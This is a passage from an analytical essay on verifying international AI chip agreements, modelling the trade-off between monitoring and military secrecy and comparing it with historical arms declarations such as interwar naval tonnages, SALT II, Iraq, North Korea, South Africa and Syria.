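The right-hand side is B's expected net gain from trying to cheat. An attempt costs 0.05 and has a one in ten chance of bringing a gain of 4 next period, so the net gain is −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.33. The left-hand side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating. A can reward B with up to the whole surplus S, and B loses that reward if the attempt succeeds, because success is public, or if A detects a failed attempt.

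When τ is 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) × 1 = 0.18. This is less than 0.33, so B would cheat and A won't agree to a deal. When τ is 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) × 1 = 0.35, which exceeds 0.33, so a deal is possible. A deal becomes possible when τ reaches about 0.27.

The strictness of the agreement matters as much as the quality of the intelligence. If a successful breach were worth only 2 instead of 4, the temptation would fall to 0.14, and the deal would hold even at τ = 0.1. Coe and Vaynman make the same point about nuclear weapons: a state needs less monitoring under a limit of a hundred warheads than under a ban, because a few hidden ones would matter less. An agreement to keep two countries' computing power roughly level might therefore hold with only satellites and spies to monitor it, but a strict ceiling on training probably would not.

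### Where the cost to security comes in

If A's own intelligence is too weak, B can open up by admitting inspectors or handing over information, such as a list of its chips. This raises the chance of detection to τ′. It may also show A where B is vulnerable, and so raise what A could expect from a conflict from M to M′. Two conditions must then hold:

δ[λ + τ′(1 − λ)]S′ ≥ −k + δλ[W − V′]

1 + δM′ − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

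Coe and Vaynman's transparency requirement is that detection be good enough. The upper inequality expresses it as before, except that S′ and V′ account for the possibility that A attacks while B is still exposed. The lower inequality is their security requirement. Its right-hand side is the total value of the dispute over all periods, which is 20 when δ is 0.95. The left-hand side adds up what each state would need to receive to keep the deal, given that A could attack while B is open and B could throw out the inspectors and start arming. If the sum is more than 20, no division of the dispute satisfies both states.

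Rearranging the security requirement shows how much exposure B can afford:

M′ − M ≤ S + k/δ − λ[W − V]

With the values in the table, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.05 − 0.4 = 0.65. The deal fails if B's openness improves A's prospects in a conflict by more than 0.65, no matter how good the inspectors are.

Suppose A's own intelligence detects one attempt in ten, the two states would otherwise end up in conflict, and B loses as much in that conflict as A gains from B's openness. The result then depends on how much useful military information A gains with each improvement in detection.

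| Gain to A in a conflict for each 0.1 added to detection | Detection needed to deter B | Highest detection that is safe for B | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.75 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.26 | No |

As the top row illustrates, if monitoring exposes nothing of military value, some deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because B can open up until A is satisfied. This depends on access making detection nearly certain. Access might do that for missiles or large data centres, but this is less plausible for a few hundred chips that could be in any office building.

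In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that without a deal, a state would stay closed to monitoring even if its rival already knew it was arming, because openness would weaken it in a conflict. A state with no violation to hide can keep inspectors out for the same reason, which is how they explain Iraq's resistance to inspectors in the 1990s. This weakens Baker and colleagues' suggestion that a refusal to cooperate be treated as a sign of cheating. A state that refused to list its intelligence sites might just be protecting them.

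The model makes some strong assumptions, including that A never mistakes innocent behaviour for cheating. In practice, a new commercial data centre could easily look like a breach. Nobody has measured the model's quantities for AI chips, so the model cannot be used to predict whether the United States and China could reach a deal.

Other models of AI agreements leave out the harm from exposing secrets. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development with declared computing power and inspections, but counts only the resources used for monitoring. In its example, two countries can sustain the pause for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out the pause from the start. If governments weighed the loss of secrets as heavily as the resources used for monitoring, the cost would effectively double. The problem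 would also get worse over time, because growing chip stocks make a secret advance quicker, so deterring one takes closer monitoring.

### How easily military chips can be told from civilian ones

The trade-off is more severe for some technologies than for others. In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed two scales for judging how severe it is. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they see more unrelated secrets if the technology is more widely used.

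Vaynman and Volpe applied the scales to 24 military technologies. These are some of their examples:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: states rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: states accept close inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, modern satellites: agreements nearly always fail |

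Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner a "dead zone" and expect AI to end up there. AI chips seem to belong there too. A B300 in a Pentagon data centre is the same product as one that answers customers' questions for a bank, and new software can switch it from one job to the other. Civilian firms use the chips widely, and the American contracts show that military use is growing. However, Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data, and their forecast for AI is mostly about software, so they have not tested the theory on chips.

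A declaration may also avoid part of the problem if the treaty limits every AI chip regardless of its use, because the verifier then only has to recognise AI chips, not decide which ones are military. Daley puts large training clusters somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to see and identify, and biotechnology, where the same vessel can make beer or a biological weapon. That is a fair judgement if the treaty counts all chips. If it exempts military chips, someone has to distinguish them from civilian ones, which makes the problem more like that of biotechnology.

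Governments can also change where a technology falls on these scales. In 1964 a proposed freeze on American and Soviet missiles failed, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its space programme, and the Americans wanted inspections to tell the missiles from the space rockets. By the early 1970s the missiles, unlike the space rockets, were in underground silos. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limits.

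For chips, Scher and Thiergart similarly suggest keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, so that inspectors could visit without seeing anything else. Scher and colleagues mention that some agreements might instead treat AI data centres as military facilities because of the danger they pose, which would make their owners more reluctant to admit anyone. Amazon's separate government regions already fit Scher and Thiergart's approach. Separation makes it safer to open the commercial halls, but it doesn't protect the government halls, because every line of their register would then describe secret work.

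### Whether better monitoring means better spying

Daley argues that powerful software for analysing compliance data can make agreement harder, although it should also let a verifier learn more from less data. Software that can find a forbidden training run in a stream of data can also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's data centres are. The monitored state also has to worry about future software, since its rival can store the data, so it hands over less. That leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. The rival then asks for more access, and opponents of the agreement at home use the doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.

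Part of this argument predates the current interest in AI agreements. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, proposed judging a new technology by how it affects what a state can detect on its own, whether inspectors can show that they control the information they collect, and how easily a cheater can hide. Daley adds that these three factors also affect one another.

In the worked example, suppose a declaration raises A's chance of detection from 0.1 to 0.2 and improves A's prospects in a conflict by 0.1. Detection is still too low for a deal. Now suppose better software raises it to 0.4 using the same declaration. If A's gain in a conflict rises to 0.3, a deal becomes possible. If the gain rises to 0.8, above the limit of 0.65, there is still no deal, but now because B is too exposed. Better analysis can therefore create an agreement or prevent one, and Daley's argument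 covers only the second case.

The 1972 SALT I agreement, which limited American and Soviet missiles, is an example of the first. Coe and Vaynman attribute it to the superpowers' growing confidence that they could monitor each other from outside. If software gets better at finding data centres in satellite images, τ rises even if B hands over nothing, and B can't prevent this by refusing to sign.

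Daley's argument also applies less to a list of chips than to the exchange of warnings Daley discusses, which would rely on detailed records of chip use. Those records would give an analyst thousands of data points, while an annual count by chip type would give a handful, many of which Epoch AI already estimates for commercial companies. A register with sites and serial numbers, updated every 90 days, would fall in between. But listing the address of a secret site would reveal it without any analysis.

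Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that the monitoring system would separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the monitored state could check what had left its territory. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government. A simpler precaution is to collect less information, with fewer updates and no details that the verifier won't use.

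### Exempting military chips

The simplest way to protect secret computing is to leave it out of the declaration. Nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks for diversion of nuclear material to weapons, exempt some military material in two ways. The five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises don't have to submit their military material to inspection. Other members must declare all their material in peaceful use, but they may withdraw some of it from safeguards for a military purpose the treaty allows, such as submarine fuel.

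Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model agreement for these other members, a state that wants to withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for military use must tell the agency and promise not to use it for nuclear weapons. The state must agree with the agency how long, or in what circumstances, the material will be outside safeguards, and keep the agency informed of its total quantity and composition. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency has no right to approve the military activity or to learn classified details about it.

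This arrangement protects secrets well, but it also gives states an obvious way to hide uranium diverted to weapons. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and by outside estimates some submarine reactors contain hundreds of kilograms. Inspectors could know how much fuel a navy had withdrawn but be unable to confirm that all of it was in the submarines. Australia and Brazil have both been negotiating such an arrangement, but no state appears to have put one into practice yet, so there is little evidence about whether states would abuse it.

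Chips would be easier to hide and repurpose than nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that inspectors can detect nuclear material at borders because it is radioactive, whereas chips have no such signature. Fuel in a working submarine is also hard to use for anything else, but a chip's owner can switch it from sorting satellite images to training a forbidden model within a day, without moving it.

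An exemption for military and intelligence chips could hide a large amount of computing. AWS and Nvidia have promised the US government 100,000 GPUs. Even if each were only as fast as an H100, a few hundred of them could reach the draft treaty's training limit within 90 days. An exemption small enough to be harmless would therefore be too small for the work that agencies already plan. If the exemption were larger, a state could stretch it further by relabelling commercial chips as military.

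*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises the worry that a state could also cheat by secretly using supposedly civilian chips for military purposes that an agreement restricts. An exemption would not prevent this, so verifiers would still have to monitor the civilian chips.

An exemption based on size would be easier to defend than one based on purpose, because nobody would need to decide which chips were military. Under Baker and colleagues' threshold of thousands of high-end chips, an army could keep a few servers on a ship or in a field headquarters without declaring them, and so could a hospital, but large intelligence sites would still have to declare their chips.

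### Declaring a single total for national security

A state could list its civilian chips by site but give only one total for its military and intelligence chips. This would hide where those chips are and how many each agency has. The United States similarly publishes a yearly total for its national intelligence programme ($71.7 billion in 2023) without saying how much each agency gets. It has also disclosed that it had 3,748 nuclear warheads in September 2023, without saying where each one was.

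For years, US intelligence officials resisted publishing their budget. In 1999 the CIA's director, George Tenet, argued in court that even the total could help foreign governments, partly because changes from year to year would show trends. Changes in declared chip holdings would show trends too. A rival that saw the total double in six months would know that something had changed, so the two sides might prefer to update it once a year.

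A single total for national security chips is difficult to check because it doesn't include locations that inspectors could visit. The best available test is to compare it with production. Suppose manufacturers' records show they delivered 20 million chips to buyers in the United States. Companies declare 19.2 million and certify that they have destroyed 200,000, and the government reports 500,000 for national security. The remaining 100,000 need an explanation. The test works only if the verifier has the manufacturers' records and those records cover smuggled chips and resales abroad. It also can't show how the 500,000 national security chips are used.

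Rounding the total would reveal less, but if the government rounded to the nearest 100,000 chips, its figure could be up to 50,000 too low without being false. That many H100s could carry out a training run far above the draft treaty's limit. A single total therefore suits an agreement that aims at a rough balance between countries much better than one that forbids large training runs.

### Managed access

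Inspectors could visit some military sites under managed access, meaning agreed limits that keep unrelated secrets out of sight. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most developed rules for this. When another member demands an inspection, the inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a sample of rooms they choose at random. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance another way. No member has ever demanded such an inspection, so the rules have not been tested in a real one.

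Managed access may work better for counting chips than for inspecting weapons. Someone who looks closely at a warhead may learn how it works, but a rack of Nvidia servers looks much the same whether it is processing intercepted messages or forecasting the weather. A state could turn off the screens, cover the labels and let an inspector count the racks. The visit would still reveal roughly how much computing power the site has, along with its power supply and cooling, which would be useful to an attacker.

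Random sampling limits what inspectors see but can still deter cheating. Suppose a site says 200 of its racks contain no AI chips, but ten of them do. Inspectors who open 20 of the 200 at random have about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten. This assumes that they can recognise the chips and that nobody moved the racks while the two sides negotiated access.

Baker and colleagues would rely more on devices, vetted by both sides, that measure what chips are doing and analyse the results confidentially. This confidentiality is mainly meant to protect models, data and code from theft. That would reassure a company that trains models in a well-known data centre, but it wouldn't hide the existence of an intelligence site, since somebody has to install the devices there.

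Managed access has the same weakness, because a state can cover sensitive equipment during an inspection but must still tell the inspector where the site is. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how Soviet objections to inspections blocked agreements with the United States for years, until the two sides settled for what satellites and other intelligence could see. For chips, a state might give the addresses of its secret sites to a neutral custodian, but it would have to trust the custodian. It might instead seal the addresses cryptographically and reveal one only when challenged, but its rival could challenge the sites it most wants to hide.

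## How truthful past arms declarations were

States have declared weapons to their rivals for about a century. In six cases, from the battleships of the 1920s to Syria's chemical weapons, later evidence shows what each state revealed, what it hid, how others found out and what it stood to gain.

### Warship tonnages between the wars

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons each and cruisers to 10,000. When a party replaced a battleship, it had to tell the others the date it laid the new keel, the ship's main dimensions and its "standard displacement", which is its weight when ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water. The London treaty of 1930 also limited each navy's total cruiser tonnage. In 1935, Germany agreed to keep its fleet to 35% of British tonnage.

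Navies generally reported the right number of large ships, but several gave false weights:

| Ships | Declared (tons) | Actual, approximate (tons) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's Zara-class cruisers | 10,000 | 11,500 | 15% |
| Italy's Littorio-class battleships | 35,000 | 40,500 | 16% |
| Germany's battleship *Bismarck* | 35,000 | 41,000 | 17% |
| Japan's Mogami-class cruisers | 8,500 | 11,000 | 29% |

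A heavier ship can carry more armour, fuel and guns, so a navy that understated weights got a stronger fleet from the same allowance. Japan had about 51,000 tons of its cruiser allowance left when it planned the Mogami class. That was enough for six ships at their declared weight but only four at their actual weight. Some of the excess was probably accidental, because ships tend to gain weight during construction, but Japan's planners already expected each ship to weigh about 9,500 tons when they declared 8,500.

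The United States relied on a generous reading of the treaty, which allowed up to 3,000 tons of extra protection on existing ships. The US Navy used this clause to list the 36,000-ton aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* at 33,000 tons each.

The naval treaties did not provide for inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections were unnecessary because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could count them. In 1932 the British Admiralty accepted that spies would miss small excesses in tonnage, but thought that any large one would be "readily detected". That was too optimistic. Britain discovered largely by luck that the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was over the limit, when the ship put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936 after an explosion and the dockyard could estimate its weight. The Admiralty accepted the tonnage Germany declared for the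 *Bismarck* for years, although the ship was 6,000 tons over the limit.

These lies did less damage than the later refusals to disclose. Japan left the naval treaty system at the end of 1936. When Britain, France and the United States asked in February 1938 whether it was building battleships above 35,000 tons, it declined to answer, though it was already building the *Yamato*, of about 64,000 tons.

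### Soviet missiles and bombers in SALT II

In the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which ended in 1972, the Soviet Union let the Americans supply the figures for Soviet forces. In SALT II it agreed to state its own. The Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces the memorandum that the two delegations signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979, with the numbers as of 1 November 1978:

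| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Launchers for submarine missiles | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
| Total | 2,284 | 2,504 |

The treaty's ceiling was 2,400 launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 at the end of 1981. The Soviet Union therefore admitted that it was 104 over the first limit and would have to remove 254 to meet the second. Its updated figures for the day of signing showed 48 more launchers for missiles with multiple warheads than seven months earlier.

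American intelligence had already reached nearly the same total. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978) includes a closed hearing from November 1977, at which the chief American negotiator, Paul Warnke, put the Soviet total at "about 2,500". He was less accurate about the American total, which he put at a little under 2,100. His lawyer corrected this to about 2,150 and explained that the figure depended on how many B-52 bombers were counted. The number declared in 1979 was more than 130 above the lawyer's figure, because the treaty's rules included B-52s that the Air Force had put in storage. An honest declarer can easily miss its own total by 6% if nobody has settled what to count.

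The numbers appear to have been accurate, but the declaration was a weak test of Soviet honesty. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States neither needed nor relied on the data for verification, because satellites could count silos and submarines. The exchange was meant to ensure that both sides applied the treaty's categories the same way. A false total would have gained the Soviet Union little and cast doubt on its other statements.

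The shared categories also left out the Soviet bomber that NATO called Backfire, which didn't count as a heavy bomber because the two sides disagreed over whether it could reach the United States. Instead, two days before the signing, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, gave President Carter a written statement about the Backfire and confirmed that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year.

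The Soviet Union did cheat later. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) points out that it developed the SS-25, a missile that SALT II prohibited, and encrypted test data that it was supposed to leave readable. When President Reagan abandoned the treaty's limits in 1986, he also cited an excess of Soviet launchers and bombers, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. None of this shows that the 1979 figures were false, and if anything, having a stated total made it easier to allege an excess later.

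Mihalka's *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* proposes testing Soviet honesty by comparing public claims about weapons with the forces deployed. By that test, the 1979 figures look much more truthful than the boasts of the late 1950s, when Nikita Khrushchev said that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The Soviet Union then had only a handful that could reach the United States, and American satellites could not yet count them.

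### Iraq's lies, and its later obstruction

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave it 15 days to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. On 18 April Iraq declared chemical weapons and 53 missiles. It denied having a biological weapons programme, and declared no weapons-usable nuclear material beyond what international inspectors already knew about.

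Much of Iraq's first declaration was false. In June 1991 inspectors, acting on intelligence, tried to stop lorries carrying away equipment for enriching uranium, and Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to an enrichment programme the next month. In March 1992 it admitted to having had 89 more missiles, and said it had secretly destroyed most of them the previous summer. The first declaration had therefore covered little more than a third of the missiles Iraq eventually acknowledged.

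The biological programme stayed hidden for longer. Inspectors learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a food for bacteria, in 1988. This was far more than its hospitals could use, and Iraq could not account for some 17 tonnes. On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. Five weeks later, in August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected. This led Iraq to admit that it had put the agents into about 160 bombs and 25 missile warheads, and to hand over hundreds of thousands of pages of documents. Coe and Vaynman attribute the discovery of what remained hidden to Kamel's chance defection, which gives the inspectors too little credit for their earlier work.

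Iraq had strong reasons for these early lies. Coe and Vaynman argue that both Saddam and the Americans expected such weapons, especially nuclear ones, to change the balance of power sharply, and that Iraq kept the experts who could rebuild the programmes. Iraq had also hidden much of its nuclear work before the war, so it had reason to think it could do so again.

Evidence that American investigators collected after the 2003 invasion indicates that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them when sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to fear of espionage. The United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and the inspectors wanted to enter the places where he was most vulnerable. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons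 work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office had concealed the weapons programmes and also managed his bodyguard. Nearly all the obstructed visits involved palaces or sites linked to this office, and on captured recordings Iraqi officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Iraq had reason to fear the inspections. Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams, and cite reports that it used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and the targets included Saddam's security forces. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN commission's work as cover for listening to Iraqi military communications. An Iraqi official could reasonably conclude that inspectors' reports were used to choose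 targets, even if most of the inspectors were looking only for weapons.

Senior officials in Washington took Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors as proof that it was hiding something. In December 2002 Iraq filed a declaration of about 12,000 pages that again denied having banned weapons. Its central claim was true this time, but few governments believed it, and the invasion followed three months later.

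Coe and Vaynman reject the explanation that Saddam was trying to keep his enemies in doubt about Iraq's weapons. But he could have wanted both to do that and to protect himself, since keeping inspectors out of a palace would serve both aims. Coe and Vaynman also argue that Iraq would have accepted full inspections, and so avoided the war, if inspections had not endangered the regime. That is harder to accept, because Congress had made Saddam's removal official American policy in 1998, and some American officials wanted him removed whatever the inspectors found.

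### Nuclear accounts in North Korea and South Africa

North Korea and South Africa, which had both made material for weapons, submitted their first nuclear inventories to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) within seven months of each other. Only South Africa's held up under inspection.

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in March 1990, when it extracted about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods. IAEA inspectors wiped dust from surfaces in the plant and sent it to laboratories. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the ratio between the two shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The dust contained plutonium of several ages, which pointed to at least three rounds of separation between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium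 also did not match the waste that North Korea said had come from the same work.

The samples showed that the declaration was false, but not by how much. The IAEA's director, Hans Blix, said the missing plutonium might amount to grams or kilograms. Outside estimates went up to about 10 kilograms, enough for one or two bombs. To settle the question, the agency asked to examine two sites that looked like hidden waste stores in American satellite photographs. North Korea said they were military sites and refused, and in March 1993 it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

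North Korea has never explained its figure. It most likely wanted to keep enough plutonium for a bomb and did not know how much a laboratory could learn from dust. The IAEA had only recently begun to investigate so closely. According to Baker, the agency's older system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, until governments strengthened it because Iraq had nearly built a bomb.

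South Africa built nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That October it gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material. The inventory included the highly enriched uranium from the weapons but did not mention the weapons, which the safeguards agreement did not require South Africa to declare. President F. W. de Klerk first disclosed them in March 1993, when he told parliament that the country had completed six bombs and started a seventh. Each bomb had contained roughly 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

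At first, the IAEA could not fully reconcile the uranium South Africa declared with what its enrichment plant should have produced. South Africa opened the plant's old operating records and let inspectors visit any site they asked for, including former weapons sites. The inspectors used the daily records to work out how much the plant could have made, and found that amount consistent with the declaration. The check was imperfect because the government had destroyed the weapons designs and many other papers before de Klerk's speech. But neither the agency nor anyone else has found hidden material in the more than 30 years since.

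By 1991 South Africa's nuclear bombs were of little use to its government. Cuban troops had left Angola, the Soviet Union was collapsing, and South Africa wanted to end its isolation. Many observers also suspect that de Klerk did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress. South Africa had given up the weapons before it declared anything, so it had little to gain by hiding uranium.

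### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Within weeks Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under a US-Russian plan. That October it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, 1,230 unfilled munitions and 41 facilities at 23 sites. American officials had estimated about 1,000 tonnes, so Syria did not understate the part of its stockpile its enemies already knew of. The last of the declared chemicals left the country by ship in June 2014.

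Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) soon found traces of nerve agents and their ingredients where Syria had declared none. Syria had amended its declaration 17 times by June 2021, once to add a plant for making the poison ricin, and the OPCW still could not call it accurate and complete. In April 2017, after Syria had supposedly given up its entire stock, sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and UN and OPCW investigators held the government responsible. The government may have honestly lost track of some records during the civil war, but that would not explain the attack.

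Syria truthfully declared a large chemical arsenal to avoid an attack, but hid a smaller capability that it later used. The full size of what it hid may become known only because President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government invited OPCW inspectors in. In April 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the OPCW suspected there were more than 100 chemical weapons sites. Assad's government had eventually admitted to 27.

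### What the truthful declarations had in common

In nearly all these cases, the declarations were truest about things that rivals could already see:

| Declaration | What rivals could already see | What was false or missing | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warships, 1922–36 | The number of ships | Part of the weight | A dry dock, later German, Italian and Japanese records |
| SALT II, 1979 | Silos, submarines and bombers | Nothing known | – |
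| Iraq, 1991 | Chemical weapons and missiles it had used in war | Most missiles, biological and nuclear programmes | Intelligence, import records, a defector |
| South Africa, 1991 | The enrichment plant | The history of the bombs, which it did not have to declare | The president's announcement |
| North Korea, 1992 | The reactor and the plutonium plant | An unknown amount of plutonium | Laboratory samples, satellites |
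| Syria, 2013 | Most of the chemical stock | Facilities, agents and munitions | Samples, later attacks |

The honest declarations may show only that states knew a lie would be caught, because satellites had already counted their weapons. South Africa is the exception, since foreign governments strongly suspected that it had bombs but did not know how many.

A change of policy best explains South Africa's honesty and also fits the later Soviet record. Egel and Vaynman note that Soviet leaders reassessed how much military secrecy they needed in the mid-1980s, which helped them accept intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Politburo had concluded that the armed forces were mostly using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. But a state that changes its policy and declares truthfully may still not be believed. After four years of proven lies, Iraq changed its policy by 1996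 and told something close to the truth in 2002. South Africa persuaded the IAEA because it also produced the records.

Exchanging figures did not guarantee honesty. The naval powers exchanged figures, as both sides did in SALT II, and several still lied about the weight of their ships. The SALT II exchange probably helped most with definitions, since each side had to apply the same categories to its own weapons.

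The threat of force led Syria, and Iraq after it lost a war, to declare weapons. Both declarations led to the destruction of large stocks, but neither was complete. A leader who expects an attack has as much reason to keep some weapons in reserve as to give some up. South Africa, which no foreign army was threatening to invade if it refused, made the most complete declaration of those that inspectors could check on the ground.

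Records that did not depend on the declarer's honesty did most to establish whether declarations were true. Inspectors used suppliers' invoices to uncover Iraq's undeclared production of bacteria for weapons, and operating logs from South Africa's uranium enrichment plant to confirm its nuclear declaration.

### What the historical record leaves out

Any list of false declarations leaves out those that were never discovered. Several of the known lies were exposed by chance, such as through an explosion aboard a cruiser or a quarrel in Saddam Hussein's family. Others emerged only because a government fell. Libya declared its chemical weapons in 2004, and inspectors worked there for years, but Muammar Gaddafi had left out several hundred shells filled with mustard agent. The new authorities revealed them after he fell in 2011. In 1990 it became known that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria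 had SS-23 missiles, a type that the Soviet Union had promised to eliminate under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Moscow had not listed these missiles and said that it did not have to, because it had handed them over before signing and no longer owned them.

A low rate of exposed lies may mean honesty or poor detection. If inspectors expose 20 false declarations in every 100, the actual number of false declarations is 20 if they catch every lie and 80 if they catch one in four. The same caution applies to Baker's finding that the strongest verification systems for nuclear agreements have had no known major failures. Baker adds that these systems have faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations.

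Six cases are also too few to estimate how often states lie in their declarations. If SALT II and South Africa count as true and the other four as false, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of lying runs from about 22% to 96%, even if the six are treated as a random sample. They are not a random sample. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, and historians pay most attention to the ones that caused a crisis and write few books about routine, accurate declarations.

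The cases are also biased toward one kind of state. Iraq, Libya and Syria were dictatorships that lost wars or collapsed, after which outsiders could search their sites and question their officials. Foreign investigators have never had that freedom in the United States or China, whose chip declarations would matter most.

### How far the comparison applies to chips

Outsiders can find and count large data centres, as they can battleships, but they can't easily tell how much each one holds. An owner that put 17% more chips in a building than it declared would be lying by the same proportion as Germany did about the *Bismarck*'s displacement. No estimate based on the building's power supply would be precise enough to detect an excess of that size.

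Interwar aircraft resemble AI chips even more closely. Coe and Vaynman explain that governments never agreed on limits for air forces, partly because factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft and airlines' planes could become bombers. AI chips are as easy to convert, and commercial companies own most of them. Inspections had worked in defeated Germany and might have solved the problem, but Britain refused them. One reason was that inspectors would have seen how low Britain's military stocks were, and France would then have doubted Britain's promise to protect it. A country with fewer working chips than its allies think could object to inspectors for the same reason.

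SALT II offers a practical remedy for the problem of conversion. The Americans could not see how many warheads a particular missile carried, so they insisted on a counting rule. Warnke explained to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that once the Soviet Union had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. The rule is a precedent for counting every AI chip regardless of its use.

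Baker finds other similarities, including the need to restrict both companies and governments and to check nationwide inventories of goods with civilian uses. Baker adds that nearly all states have agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that Washington and Moscow even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. States can therefore accept disclosing locations when they care enough about the agreement, though Baker doubts that they care as much about AI yet.

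The comparison with chips fails most clearly on physical evidence. Dust from North Korea's plant showed inspectors what the plant had done years earlier, but chips leave no such trace once they are removed. An inspector could not swab an empty data hall and learn that it had once held 5,000 H100s. Chipmakers' sales records, however, should be a better check than Iraq's import records or South Africa's plant logs, at least where the manufacturers share them. They would help much less with chips that a state makes domestically, and they would not show where chips went if they were smuggled after the first sale.

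Another difference is that in all six cases the state declared weapons it controlled itself, while a government declaring chips would mostly be passing on what companies had told it. A national total could therefore be false even if no official had lied. Inspectors would have to judge whether the government knew the total was false, and a dishonest government could always blame a company. But private ownership also makes secrets harder to keep, because landlords, lenders, insurers and former employees all know something about the chips.

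Hiding AI chips can also mean losing rental income. North Korea lost no income by hiding its plutonium, which earned it nothing. But 5,000 H100s rented continuously at $2 an hour each could earn about $88 million a year, and an owner who hid them would lose that income unless it found customers who kept quiet. A state that wants the chips for a secret programme might consider this a small loss.

Hidden chips also lose value quickly, whereas the main form of plutonium in weapons has a half-life of about 24,000 years. In 2024 Meta reported that faulty GPUs or GPU memory had interrupted a training run on 16,384 H100s 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, about 9% would fail in a year, and a hidden stock would shrink by a quarter in three years without replacements. Most faults are less serious, so the real loss would be slower. Newer chips would also outperform the remaining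 ones, though that matters less under a fixed limit on training.

That short useful life is less reassuring given how long the truth took to come out in past cases. The IAEA had evidence against North Korea within months, but Iraq's germ weapons stayed hidden for four years after its first declaration, and Syria was still amending its list after seven. If chips stayed hidden that long, most would be obsolete when they were found, but their owner would already have used them.

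## How the risk of being caught changes the incentive to lie

A government that wants to leave chips out of its declaration has to weigh what it could do with them against what would happen if someone found them. It can't estimate the odds of discovery from history, because nobody knows how many past lies went unnoticed. But simple arithmetic can show roughly how high those odds must be before lying is no longer worthwhile.

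### The basic calculation

Let G be what a state gains from a lie that works, and L what it loses if the verifier catches it, both compared with telling the truth. If the chance of detection is p, the expected value of lying is (1 − p)G − pL. This is positive, so lying pays, only when

p < G/(G + L)

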